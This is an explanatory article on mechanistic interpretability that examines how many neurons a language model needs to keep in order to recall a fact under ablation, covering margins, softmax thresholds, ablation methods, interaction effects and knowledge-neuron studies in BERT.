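# How many neurons must survive for a language model to recall a fact: redundancy and thresholds under ablation

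## What does it mean for neurons to carry a fact, and how is it tested?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". It computes this answer using millions or billions of numbers tuned during training, and no line of its code contains the fact. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks produce their outputs, want to know which parts of the computation the answer depends on. Their standard experiment is ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution, run the same prompt again, and check whether "Paris" is still the most probable next token.

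Removing one or several neurons may change a model's output very little, but removing a few more can change its answer. How many neurons must survive for the model to answer correctly depends on what each neuron contributes and how the experimenter removes that contribution.

### From the prompt to the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one plan. The model first looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of the prompt. That vector starts a running sum, the residual stream, and each position in the prompt has its own. Every layer then adds to the sum twice. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, for instance from "France" to "is". Its MLP block, which many papers call the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large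 Language Models*, write the step as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $A$ is what the heads add and $F$ is what the MLP block adds. Nothing in this scheme erases anything: a later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. After the last layer, the sum at the final position (here, the position of "is") determines the next token.

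An MLP neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP block, with a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, $v$. Its activation, $m$, is a nonlinear function of the inner product of the input weights and the incoming stream. The neuron adds $mv$ to the stream, and the block's output is the sum over all its neurons, $F = \sum_k m_k v_k$. Only the activation changes with the prompt and position, since the output vector is fixed. GPT2-large, one of the two models in Yu and Ananiadou's experiments, has 36 layers with 5,120 neurons each, about 184,000 in all. Llama-7B has roughly 352,000.

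This way of splitting up the MLP comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). They interpreted the input weights as a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and the output vector as a value, which pushes the prediction towards certain tokens. To test this, they took 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text snippets that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as snippets about television shows or snippets that end in a time range. The values fit this interpretation less closely. In the upper layers, the token that a value vector favoured most matched the actual next token of its key's top snippet only about 3.5% of the time, though this is still thousands of times better than chance.

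Geva and colleagues' measurements are evidence against the idea, suggested by the memory metaphor, that each fact has one slot. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in it. The inputs were ordinary snippets of text, not factual questions. The key-value decomposition itself has held up. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum plus a constant bias vector, which remains even if an experimenter removes every neuron in the block.

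Yu and Ananiadou distinguish value neurons, which sit in the deep layers and raise the correct token's score directly, from query neurons, which help to activate the value neurons. A neuron can therefore matter for "Paris" even if its output vector doesn't point towards "Paris". The word "carrier" covers both kinds, and means any neuron, attention head or layer whose activity raises the model's score for the correct completion of a given fact on a given prompt. Calling a neuron a carrier is a weaker claim than calling it a "knowledge neuron", the popular term, because a carrier need not store anything.

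### Logits, probabilities and the margin

To get a prediction, the model compares the final stream vector with one weight vector per token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The completion probability is the value of $p$ for the correct token.

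Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "Paris" with a logit of 5 and "Lyon" with a logit of 3. The margin, the correct token's logit minus its competitor's, is 2, and the completion probability is 0.88. Removing a neuron that added 1 to the logit of "Paris" lowers the margin to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Removing two more like it lowers the margin to −1 and the probability to 0.27, and the most likely answer changes to "Lyon", which is called a flip.

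Removing each neuron in this example lowered the margin by the same amount but lowered the probability by different amounts. Had the margin started at 6, losing the first neuron would have moved the probability only from 0.998 to 0.993, a change that is easy to miss. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. They trust the logit difference most, because components add to the stream and logits are a very nearly linear readout of it, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream first. The margin is also unaffected by anything that raises both tokens' logits equally, such as a neuron that favours city names in general.

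The margin can also shrink or grow because the competitor's score changed. If the competitor scored higher than the correct answer before the ablation, damage that flattens all the predictions can look like an improvement. The experimenter also has to pick the competitor, and a margin against "Lyon" can stay positive even when "the" overtakes both "Lyon" and the correct answer.

### Four ways to take a neuron out

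To remove a neuron, researchers replace its activation with another number and recompute the later layers. Interventions differ in which number they use, and therefore in what remains of the neuron's contribution.

| Intervention | New value of the activation | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | All other components, but nothing of this neuron, not even its usual background level |
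| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a reference set of prompts | Whatever the reference prompts have in common |
| Resampling | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random | A level the neuron really reaches, with information from an unrelated text |
| Patching from a chosen prompt | Its value on a prompt that differs in one known respect | Everything the two prompts share |

The details of these methods vary. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compute means over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position, whereas other experimenters use a single average. For replacement activations taken from a chosen prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the original prompt "The Colosseum is in". Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question, while substituting those from the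 Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language and may leave the factual recall untouched.

A neuron's measured effect depends on the value that replaces its activation, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the France prompt, and its output vector adds 0.4 to the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" per unit of activation. Zero ablation lowers the margin by 1.2. If the neuron averages 2 across prompts about capitals, mean ablation over those prompts lowers it by only 0.4, since most of the neuron's activity on the France prompt has to do with capitals in general. If its activation on "The capital of Italy is" is 0.5, patching from that prompt lowers the margin by 1.0. The replacement value also affects how many components must survive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which removes whole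 attention heads and MLP blocks, reports that a pared-down model needs more surviving components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to keep its performance, probably because zeros put later layers in states that don't normally occur.

Studies also differ in what they count as one neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Yu and Ananiadou set a neuron's weights to zero, which removes it at every position. A count of 200 nodes in the first scheme may therefore correspond to far fewer distinct neurons.

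### Removing a group, or removing everything else

An intervention can be used in two basic experiments. The first removes a group of neurons and keeps the rest of the network. If the model's answer changes, the group was necessary on that prompt and is called a removal set. The second keeps a group and removes all the other candidates. If the model still answers correctly, the group is a sufficient set.

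A group of neurons can be necessary even when no single member is. If neurons A, B and C each add 1 to the margin of "Paris" over "Lyon", and the rest of the network subtracts 1.5, the total margin is 1.5. Removing any one of the three leaves a margin of 0.5, so "Paris" still wins. Removing any two leaves −0.5, and the answer flips. Every pair is therefore both a removal set and a sufficient set, and the recall threshold (the number of surviving carriers below which the model no longer prefers the correct completion) is two out of three. If A instead adds 2 and B and C add 0.5 each, the total is the same, but A alone is enough to keep "Paris" on top, and B and C together are not. The threshold therefore depends on which carriers survive as well as on how many.

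In both versions the contributions add up, and each single removal changes the margin even when the answer stays the same. Redundancy is harder to see when A, B and C add nothing to the logits directly but all feed a later neuron D, which reaches its full activation as soon as any one of them is active. Removing one or two of them then changes nothing, but removing all three takes away D's entire contribution. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an OR gate and the additive case an ADDER. In an AND gate, D needs all of its inputs, so losing any one of them is enough to stop it.

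Many papers replace the yes-or-no question about the answer with a graded score. Arora and colleagues define the faithfulness of a group $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average margin, $M$ the intact model, $C$ the model with only the group kept, and $\varnothing$ the model with every candidate ablated. A score of 1 means that the group does everything the full set did. Their second score, completeness, uses the same formula with the group removed and everything else kept, and there the ideal is 0. On sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B came close to both ideals under mean ablation. That is a result about grammar, and facts may well behave differently. The standard is also stricter than recall requires. In the first three-neuron example, keeping two neurons gives a faithfulness of only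 0.67, and yet the answer is right.

The word "sufficient" has a second use, which can give much smaller neuron counts. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, the experimenter runs a corrupted prompt and pastes in activations from the clean one to see which of them restore the answer. Their toy circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Pasting in that neuron's clean activation is enough to restore "Prize", but that activation already depends on the information the head copied. If the experimenter instead keeps only the neuron and lets it compute its activation from ablated inputs, the circuit no longer produces "Prize".

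Neither test shows that a group is the only place where the model computes a fact. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that a sufficient group need not be necessary, because another pathway may work equally well. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They also class necessity claims about single inputs as counterfactual and hard to verify. This seems less of a problem for a fixed network, because anyone can rerun the same prompt with the group removed. Showing that no other group computes the fact is harder, because it requires ruling out groups that nobody has tested.

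### Choosing the candidates

Nobody can test all groups, and even testing neurons singly is expensive, because each ablation needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. So most studies begin with an estimate. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation tells how fast the margin changes as that activation changes a little. Multiplying it by the size of the planned change gives a predicted effect:

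$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on the prompt, $a_i'$ is its replacement and $M$ is the margin. For zero ablation $a_i'$ is 0, so the estimate is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. Removing the neuron with activation 3 and slope 0.4 is therefore predicted to lower the margin by 1.2. This method, called attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score all components. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components with real interventions.

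Estimates from attribution patching are worth checking against measured effects because the two can differ widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak match between them for connections between components ($R^2 = 0.27$). Kramár and colleagues trace some of the errors to saturation, where the gradient is near zero at the current activation although a large change would matter, and others to positive and negative effects that nearly cancel. According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network, and a correction based only on the neuron's own nonlinearity made the estimates worse. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured some effects exactly and used them to correct the rest. This cut the error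 in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79% for the attention heads of two Qwen models. For single prompts and MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the reduction was 17% to 26%.

All of this improves the estimate for one component at a time. When an experimenter changes a group, the effect to second order is

$$\Delta_{\text{group}} \approx \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$$

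with $\delta_i$ the change in activation $i$, $g_i$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The last sum holds the interactions between pairs, and no ranking of single neurons contains it. Measuring it in full for GPT2-large would mean about 17 billion pairs. Zhang, Zheng and Wang say outright that accurate single effects do not show that a group works when someone intervenes on it jointly.

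This problem is worst for OR gates. While B and C are active, A's gradient is zero, but so is the exact effect of removing A, so a better estimator would not help. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient rankings find none of the members of an OR gate when components are removed from an intact model. Searches that remove components one after another do somewhat better, because removing C has a measurable effect once A and B are gone, but they recover only part of the gate. Denoising finds the whole OR gate but misses AND gates, which is why Chen and colleagues combine the two directions. An experimenter who ranks neurons once on the intact network and then removes the top of the list may never remove A, B or C, and the model may still recall "Paris" because of those three.

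## Why can removing a few more neurons suddenly change the answer?

Llama-3.1-8B has six neurons, spread over six layers, that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing any one of them does almost no damage, while removing several together starts to disrupt the prediction. This result is about grammar, but neurons that carry a fact could produce the same pattern, even without influencing one another. Equal contributions that add up are enough, because of how softmax turns logits into probabilities.

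### Equal carriers

Suppose that $r$ carriers of a fact survive, that each adds $c$ to the margin, and that the rest of the network on its own gives a negative margin $b$. The margin is then

$$m(r) = b + c\,r$$

If the correct token has only one competitor, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the correct token's exponential leaves

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The correct token scores higher than its competitors while $m$ is above zero, so the recall threshold is $r^* = -b/c$. For a model with 12 carriers, $b = -6$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is 6. The table shows what happens as this model loses carriers. Its fourth column gives the probability with 100 equally strong competitors instead of one.

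| Carriers removed | Margin | Probability, one competitor | Probability, 100 competitors | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.80 | Correct |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.17 | Correct |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.03 | Correct |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Tie |
| 7 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.004 | Wrong |
| 9 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | Wrong |

When there is only one competing answer, each removal divides the odds on the correct answer by the same factor, about 2.7. This barely changes the correct answer's probability when the odds are 400 to 1, but changes it a lot near even odds. The first three removals together lower the probability by less than 5 percentage points, while the sixth and seventh together lower it by 46.

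The probability always falls from 90% to 10% over a span of 4.4 logits, as the margin drops from about 2.2 to about −2.2. Covering that span means removing $4.4/c$ carriers, or a share $4.4/(nc)$ of all $n$ carriers. In the example this is over a third of them, so the fall is fairly gradual. Dividing the same support among 120 carriers that contribute 0.1 logits each doesn't make it steeper, because the fall then takes 44 carriers, which is the same share. Measured by the share of carriers removed, the fall is steeper only when the total support, $nc$, is larger.

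If the answer flips after a fraction $f$ of the carriers is removed, the intact margin $M$ must equal $f n c$, and the answer's probability falls from 90% to 10% over a fraction $4.4f/M$ of the carriers. A model that kept its answer until about half the carriers were gone, and then made this fall within 5% of them, would need an intact margin of about 44 logits. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured a margin of 8.2 logits on a prompt that asks Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct which of two named people received an item. With that margin, the same fall would take about 27% of the carriers. A long plateau followed by a sharp drop on a single prompt is therefore a reason to doubt that the contributions simply add.

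The total can also be large while the intact margin is ordinary, if $b$ is strongly negative. With 100 carriers, $c = 1$ and $b = -94$, the margin starts at 6, and removing six carriers reduces it to zero. The fall is steep relative to the share of carriers removed, but it comes after only a few removals, so this model has very little redundancy despite its 100 carriers.

### Unequal carriers and changing competitors

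Real carriers contribute different amounts, so the margin is $b$ plus the sum of the survivors' contributions. Suppose three of the 12 carriers add 2.5 each and the other nine add 0.5 each, with $b$ still at −6. The intact margin is again 6. The answer flips at the third removal if the largest carriers are removed first, but not until the tenth if the smallest are removed first.

A model's components can contribute unevenly to its accuracy on specialist vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on one task, removing one attention head lowered accuracy by 6.5% in a general-purpose model and 7.3% in a medical one. Removing any one of the other four top-ranked components lowered it by less than 0.7%. On a second task, no component stood out, and in the medical model the most damaging of ten random removals lowered accuracy more than removing any of the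 top five components. These figures are for whole components and are averaged over many questions, so they don't measure the contributions to any one answer.

Some neurons lower the probability of the right answer. In an experiment described in *Darkness Visible* (2026), zeroing neurons that an earlier attribution method had identified as knowledge neurons raised the probability of the right completion on 17 of 20 factual prompts, by up to 24 percentage points. By the definition used here, those neurons weren't carriers on those 17 prompts. If a removal list mixes such neurons with real carriers, recall can improve before it gets worse, and the point at which the answer flips then depends heavily on the order of the list.

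With $K$ equally strong competitors, the probability is $1/(1 + Ke^{-m})$, which shifts the whole curve to the right by $\ln K$ logits without changing its width. In the table's 100-competitor column, the correct token is still the model's first choice at a probability of 3%. A study that measured probability would show recall as already lost by then, while one that measured top-1 accuracy (whether the most probable token is the right one) would show no change until accuracy dropped from 1 to 0 around the sixth removal. On a single prompt, top-1 accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so it jumps even when the last removal barely changes the margin.

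The strongest competitor may also change as neurons are removed. Suppose the margin of "Paris" over "Lyon" starts at 4 and falls by 0.25 with each removal, while its margin over "the" starts at 8 and falls by 1. "Lyon" is the strongest competitor for the first five removals. "The" then overtakes it and ties with "Paris" at the eighth removal. The margin over the strongest competitor therefore falls much faster after the fifth removal, even though every contribution in the example is additive.

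The choice of margin also matters for the "an" neurons. They promote vowel-initial words as a group, so the relevant margin is probably the one between all such words and all the others. Shilov and colleagues report that the model's top word had an average probability of 0.57 before any ablation. From that figure, the one-competitor formula predicts that losing a sizeable vote should have an immediate effect. But the group margin could be large even when the top word, such as "essential", shares its probability with several other vowel-initial words. The additive model would then predict weak effects from single removals.

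### What averaging does to a threshold

Most published curves are averages, and averaging can hide a sharp drop. If the experimenter removes random subsets of the 12 unequal carriers above, the model answers correctly for more than 99% of subsets after three removals, 64% after five, 50% after six and 36% after seven. In any one sequence of removals, the answer flips once and stays wrong. The average falls gradually because some subsets include large carriers and others don't. With equal carriers, the average would drop as sharply as any single sequence, since every subset of a given size leaves the same margin.

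Averaging over facts has the same result for a different reason. Suppose 100 facts each have 12 equal carriers, but ten of the facts flip at the first removal, ten more at the second, and so on. Average accuracy then falls in a straight line from 100% to zero over ten removals, even though each fact flips at a single removal. The height of the curve at each point is the share of facts whose threshold the experimenter hasn't yet crossed. Its slope shows how much the thresholds vary between facts, but very little about how any one fact is lost.

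A steep average curve therefore means that many facts failed at about the same point. They may have similar margins, or the ablation may have damaged something they all depend on. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports an example of such shared damage in two vision-language models, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose at least a thousandfold.

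### What gives a fact its margin

The additive model takes $b$ and $c$ as given. An analysis of MLP blocks with hand-constructed weights shows where such numbers might come from. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, store $F$ facts in one block, each as a key vector $k_i$ (what the question looks like to the block) and a value vector $v_i$ (the answer). The block answers correctly if its output has a larger inner product with the right value than with any other. The margin of fact $i$ over a wrong answer $j$ splits into two parts:

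$$\gamma_{i,j} = \langle v_i - v_j, v_i\rangle K(k_i,k_i) + \sum_{t\neq i}\langle v_i - v_j, v_t\rangle K(k_t,k_i)$$

The function $K$ measures how strongly the query $k_i$ activates the stored fact $t$. The first term is the signal, the fact's own support. The second term is cross-talk, the sum of what all the other stored facts add when the block receives this query. Because $K$ is a sum over the hidden neurons, every neuron contributes to both terms and no neuron belongs to just one fact.

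When the keys and values point in random directions, the smallest margin in the block obeys

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{w\,d}}$$

where $w$ is the number of hidden neurons, $d$ the length of the vectors and $C$ a constant. More facts reduce the guaranteed margin and more neurons raise it. The margins that Garcia and colleagues measured followed this scaling closely ($R^2 \ge 0.97$). Clustered vectors make the cross-talk worse. If two keys are similar, a query for one activates the other, and this does most harm when the facts that get activated also have easily confused answers.

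Garcia and colleagues varied the width of the block rather than deleting neurons from it, but the effect of random deletion follows from their construction. The hidden neurons have independent random weights, so a random selection of survivors is a narrower block of the same design, apart from an overall scale factor. If the cross-talk bound is half the signal with all the neurons present, it rises to about 0.71 of the signal when half remain and equals the signal when a quarter remain, where the guarantee ends. The number of survivors needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to $F\log F$, so a block that stores more facts can lose fewer neurons before the guarantee ends, even if it answered every query correctly before any were removed. The bound applies to the worst-placed fact, and most of the others would survive further deletions.

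A margin just above zero was too small for reliable recall in experiments by Garcia and colleagues. They placed a fact-storing block behind a frozen attention layer that had to find a key among irrelevant tokens and pass it on. The attention layer passed on a slightly wrong version of the key, and the worst-case error grew with the number of irrelevant tokens. As they widened the block, it stored every fact as soon as its smallest margin became positive, but accuracy on the full task lagged until the margins were well above zero. The share of facts with a large enough margin closely tracked that accuracy. If the same holds in larger models, the extra neurons that carry a fact partly protect its recall from noise, and losing some of them could change the answer on a long, distracting prompt even if it makes no difference on a short one. So far the evidence comes from single-layer transformers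 on artificial tasks.

### When contributions don't add up

So far, we have assumed that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged. This is true of two neurons in the same MLP block at a given position, because they receive the same input and their outputs add exactly. It may not be true of carriers in different layers, because the later ones compute their activations from a residual stream that includes the earlier ones' outputs. Even within a layer, the MLP block's input usually includes what the attention heads have just added.

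A neuron that helps carry a fact can also activate others that do. Suppose neuron A adds only 0.2 to the margin directly but activates three later neurons, B, C and D, which add 1.5 each, while the rest of the network contributes −2. The intact margin is 2.7. Removing B lowers it to 1.2, and the answer stays the same. Removing A as well lowers it to −2 and changes the answer. A plot of the margin would show a sudden drop of 3.2 at that step, though A's direct contribution is only 0.2. In the intact network, removing A alone lowers the margin by 4.7 and removing B alone lowers it by 1.5. Adding these effects gives 6.2, but removing both lowers the margin by only 4.7, because B contributes nothing without A. With an OR gate, where either of two neurons is enough to activate the later ones, the sum is instead too low, because removing just one of the two has no effect.

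*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured such dependencies among the attention heads of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Some heads detect the repeated name, and later heads use that information to steer the model away from it. In all 36 pairs made of one head of each kind, removing both heads reduced performance by less than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone. The difference was up to 0.5 logits.

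In the same model, replacing the activations of the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the margin by about 4.8 logits, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads helped while the 26 were intact, and replacing their activations alone lowered the margin by 1.4 logits. After the 26 had been replaced, the others favoured the wrong name, so replacing them too raised the margin by 1.1. Removing more components can therefore undo part of the damage, which could not happen if every component made a fixed contribution towards the right answer. Later components can also compensate for a loss by changing their own output (self-repair), and this can prolong the plateau before a drop.

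Normalisation is another source of interaction. The network rescales the stream to a standard length before most components read it, so if an ablation shortens the stream, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. In the last step before the logits, normalisation that only rescales, as in Llama and Qwen models, multiplies every logit by the same positive factor. This may raise a margin from 1 to 2 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, but it can't turn a positive margin negative. Normalisation earlier in the network can move the threshold, because it changes the inputs of later neurons, whose responses are nonlinear.

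### The theory of conditional collapse

Removing parts of a model together can also leave it working perfectly on one form of a question and consistently wrong on another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives when this should happen. In the main test task, the context lists keys with their values, and the network must return the value of one key. A marker indicates whether the displayed key is the true one or a coded one that the network must first decode. Both forms require the same answer.

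The theory rests on four assumptions. First, the computation that separates the two forms is a sum of carriers in the residual stream, each a fixed direction multiplied by a strength that depends on the input. Second, these directions span only a small part of the stream's dimensions. Third, removing carriers leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. Fourth, the sign of a linear score determines whether the reading is literal or decoded. Khemais says that no proof uses the second assumption quantitatively.

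Take a matched pair of inputs, A in literal form with a score $g_A > 0$ and B in coded form with $g_B < 0$, both of which the network reads correctly. Removing a set $S$ of carriers subtracts

$$q_S(x) = \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

from the score, where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of carrier $i$ on input $x$ and $\beta_i$ its effect per unit. Input A flips exactly when $q_S(x_A) > g_A$, and B exactly when $q_S(x_B) < g_B$. This is the additive margin model again, with contributions that can differ in size and sign from one input to the next.

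According to the collapse theorem, the removal sends both scores to their average when it changes them by equal and opposite amounts and nothing outside $S$ still distinguishes the two inputs. If $g_A = 5$ and $g_B = -3$, both scores become 1. The network then reads both inputs literally, and gets A right and B wrong every time. It can no longer choose between readings, but it can still look up values, so testing only literal inputs would reveal no damage.

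A carrier can look decisive in a patching experiment but dispensable in an ablation, because patching changes the score by the difference between the carrier's strengths on two inputs, while ablation removes its strength on only one. Suppose input B has a score of −1, and each carrier contributes −0.5 on B and 1 on input A. Patching any one carrier from A into B adds 1.5 to the score and flips the reading, while ablating it on B adds only 0.5 and leaves the reading unchanged. This can happen even if no later component compensates for the ablation.

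Removing an attention head violates the third assumption because it changes the input of the MLP block in the same layer. Khemais's third result is an exact formula for the resulting error, which is zero if the experimenter ablates only the MLP block.

Khemais tested this on five four-layer transformers with a ten-token vocabulary, trained from scratch on the marker task. In one of them, removing a single head made the network decode 93% of the keys it should have read literally, while it still got 96% of the coded ones right. Removing the MLP block in the same layer as well restored the literal answers, with 99.7% correct, but the network now read 97.7% of the coded inputs literally. Two removals that both meet the theorem's conditions can't give opposite results like this. The larger removal failed the first condition by a wide margin, which can happen even if every contribution adds. The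 reversal therefore doesn't prove an interaction, although Khemais points out that one may have played a part.

The additive theory predicts worse as the measured interaction grows (rank correlation −0.83), but there is no cutoff that could be applied to another model. In an initial 14 ablations, the theory worked when the interaction was below about 7 logits and failed when it was above about 10, with no cases in between. Khemais then applied this cutoff rule unchanged to all 39 possible ablations of the same networks. The rule failed on nine, and Khemais withdrew the claim. The companion study on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which used the two-names task, also had mixed results. Zeroing the six components found for each of five prompt pairs reduced the difference between the two scores to between 17% and 40% of its original size in four pairs, but only to 76% in the fifth. Nobody has yet tested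 the theory on factual recall in a pretrained model.

### Telling the cases apart

The first check is to plot the margin over a fixed competitor alongside the probability. If the probability drops suddenly while the margin falls in a straight line, as in the 12-carrier example, softmax accounts for the drop. Carriers with unequal effects also produce a bent margin curve, so a bend alone is not evidence of interaction. To test for interaction, researchers can measure the effect of removing each carrier alone from the intact network, then predict the margin after each successive removal by subtracting the running total of these effects from the intact margin. If the measured margins match the predictions, the carriers' contributions add.

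For two carriers, the interaction is the joint loss minus both single losses:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

A positive interaction means that each carrier made up for the other's loss, as redundant carriers do. A negative interaction fits a chain in which one carrier is useless without the other. Khemais computed the interaction between one attention head and one MLP block in Qwen for each of three prompt pairs, and found values of 7%, 12% and 33% of the summed single effects. With interactions of that size, the single effects would roughly predict the joint effect, but could still mispredict the model's answer on a prompt near its threshold.

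For a larger group, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Twelve carriers have 4,083 such subsets, but one joint ablation is enough to find the total of their interaction terms, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. That total can be near zero even when individual terms are large, because terms of opposite sign cancel. In the small networks trained on the marker task, Khemais found a median interaction of 0.30 logits for ablations that spanned several layers, while the part that came from interactions between layers had a median of 0.59. Repeating the comparison for groups of several sizes is therefore safer.

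Another test patches a single component in both directions between a clean and a corrupted prompt. If the components' effects simply add, the two patches change the margin by equal and opposite amounts. For one head in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring the clean activation in the corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58 logits, but putting the corrupted activation into the clean run lowered it by only 0.29. The gap grows with the distance between the two activations, at a roughly constant rate in the six heads they examined. The same components may therefore look additive when the replacement comes from a nearly identical prompt, and interact strongly when it comes from a very different one.

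## How many neurons carry one fact?

Published estimates range from one neuron to tens of thousands, and much of the variation comes from researchers counting different things. Some looked for neurons that help recall a single fact, such as the capital of Ireland. Others looked for neurons that help recall everything a model knows about one person or place, or every fact of one type. Studies also differ in how they define a neuron, how they remove neurons and how they measure success.

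### A few neurons per fact in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT-base, an older model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, instead of continuing a text. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. The test set held 27,738 facts from 34 relations (types of fact, such as "capital of" or "place of birth"), with almost nine phrasings per relation on average.

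To find candidates, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, which reduce the saturation problem of an ordinary gradient by adding up the slopes at many points between zero and the neuron's current activation. For a neuron with activation $a$, the score is

$$\text{Attr} = a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha = P(a) - P(0)$$

where $P(x)$ is the completion probability when this neuron's activation is $x$ and everything else runs as usual. The second step is just the fundamental theorem of calculus. Apart from the small error of replacing the integral with 20 steps, the score is therefore the probability that the model loses when someone zeroes this neuron alone. That makes it a better estimate than a single gradient, but it still misses the members of OR gates.

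Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the top score on a prompt and reappeared in most phrasings of the same fact. They started with a cutoff of 70% of the phrasings, then adjusted it for each relation in steps of 5 percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact, and most of these neurons were in the top layers.

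So the handful of neurons found per fact depends partly on how the search is set up. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) left the cutoff at 70% and found averages ranging from 0.17 to 10.5 neurons per fact across six relations from the same dataset.

Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36. When Dai and colleagues instead picked a similar number of neurons by how active they were, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Synced (2021) reported larger effects from the first version of the paper, a 37% fall and a 46% rise.

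### Lower probabilities, same answers

A fall of 29% often isn't enough to change the answer. A completion probability of 0.90 would drop to 0.64, leaving the correct token far ahead of every other. Any answer that starts above about 0.71 would stay above 0.5, so no other token could be more likely. In an early Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, one commenter reasonably concluded that these neurons don't contain everything the model knows about the question.

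Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They edited the output vectors of about four neurons per fact, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. This changed the model's top answer in 48.5% of cases and made it the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. The selected neurons clearly have some specific influence over the fact. But this edit is a much stronger intervention than ablation, because it adds support for a competing answer as well as removing support for the correct one, and it still left about half of the original answers unchanged.

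Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. Their main test used pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" either agrees with its noun or doesn't. The search found one BERT neuron for the plural in every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another for the singular in 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Both neurons were in the upper layers, as were the neurons for facts, and the number of neurons per grammatical pattern was in the same range as the number per fact.

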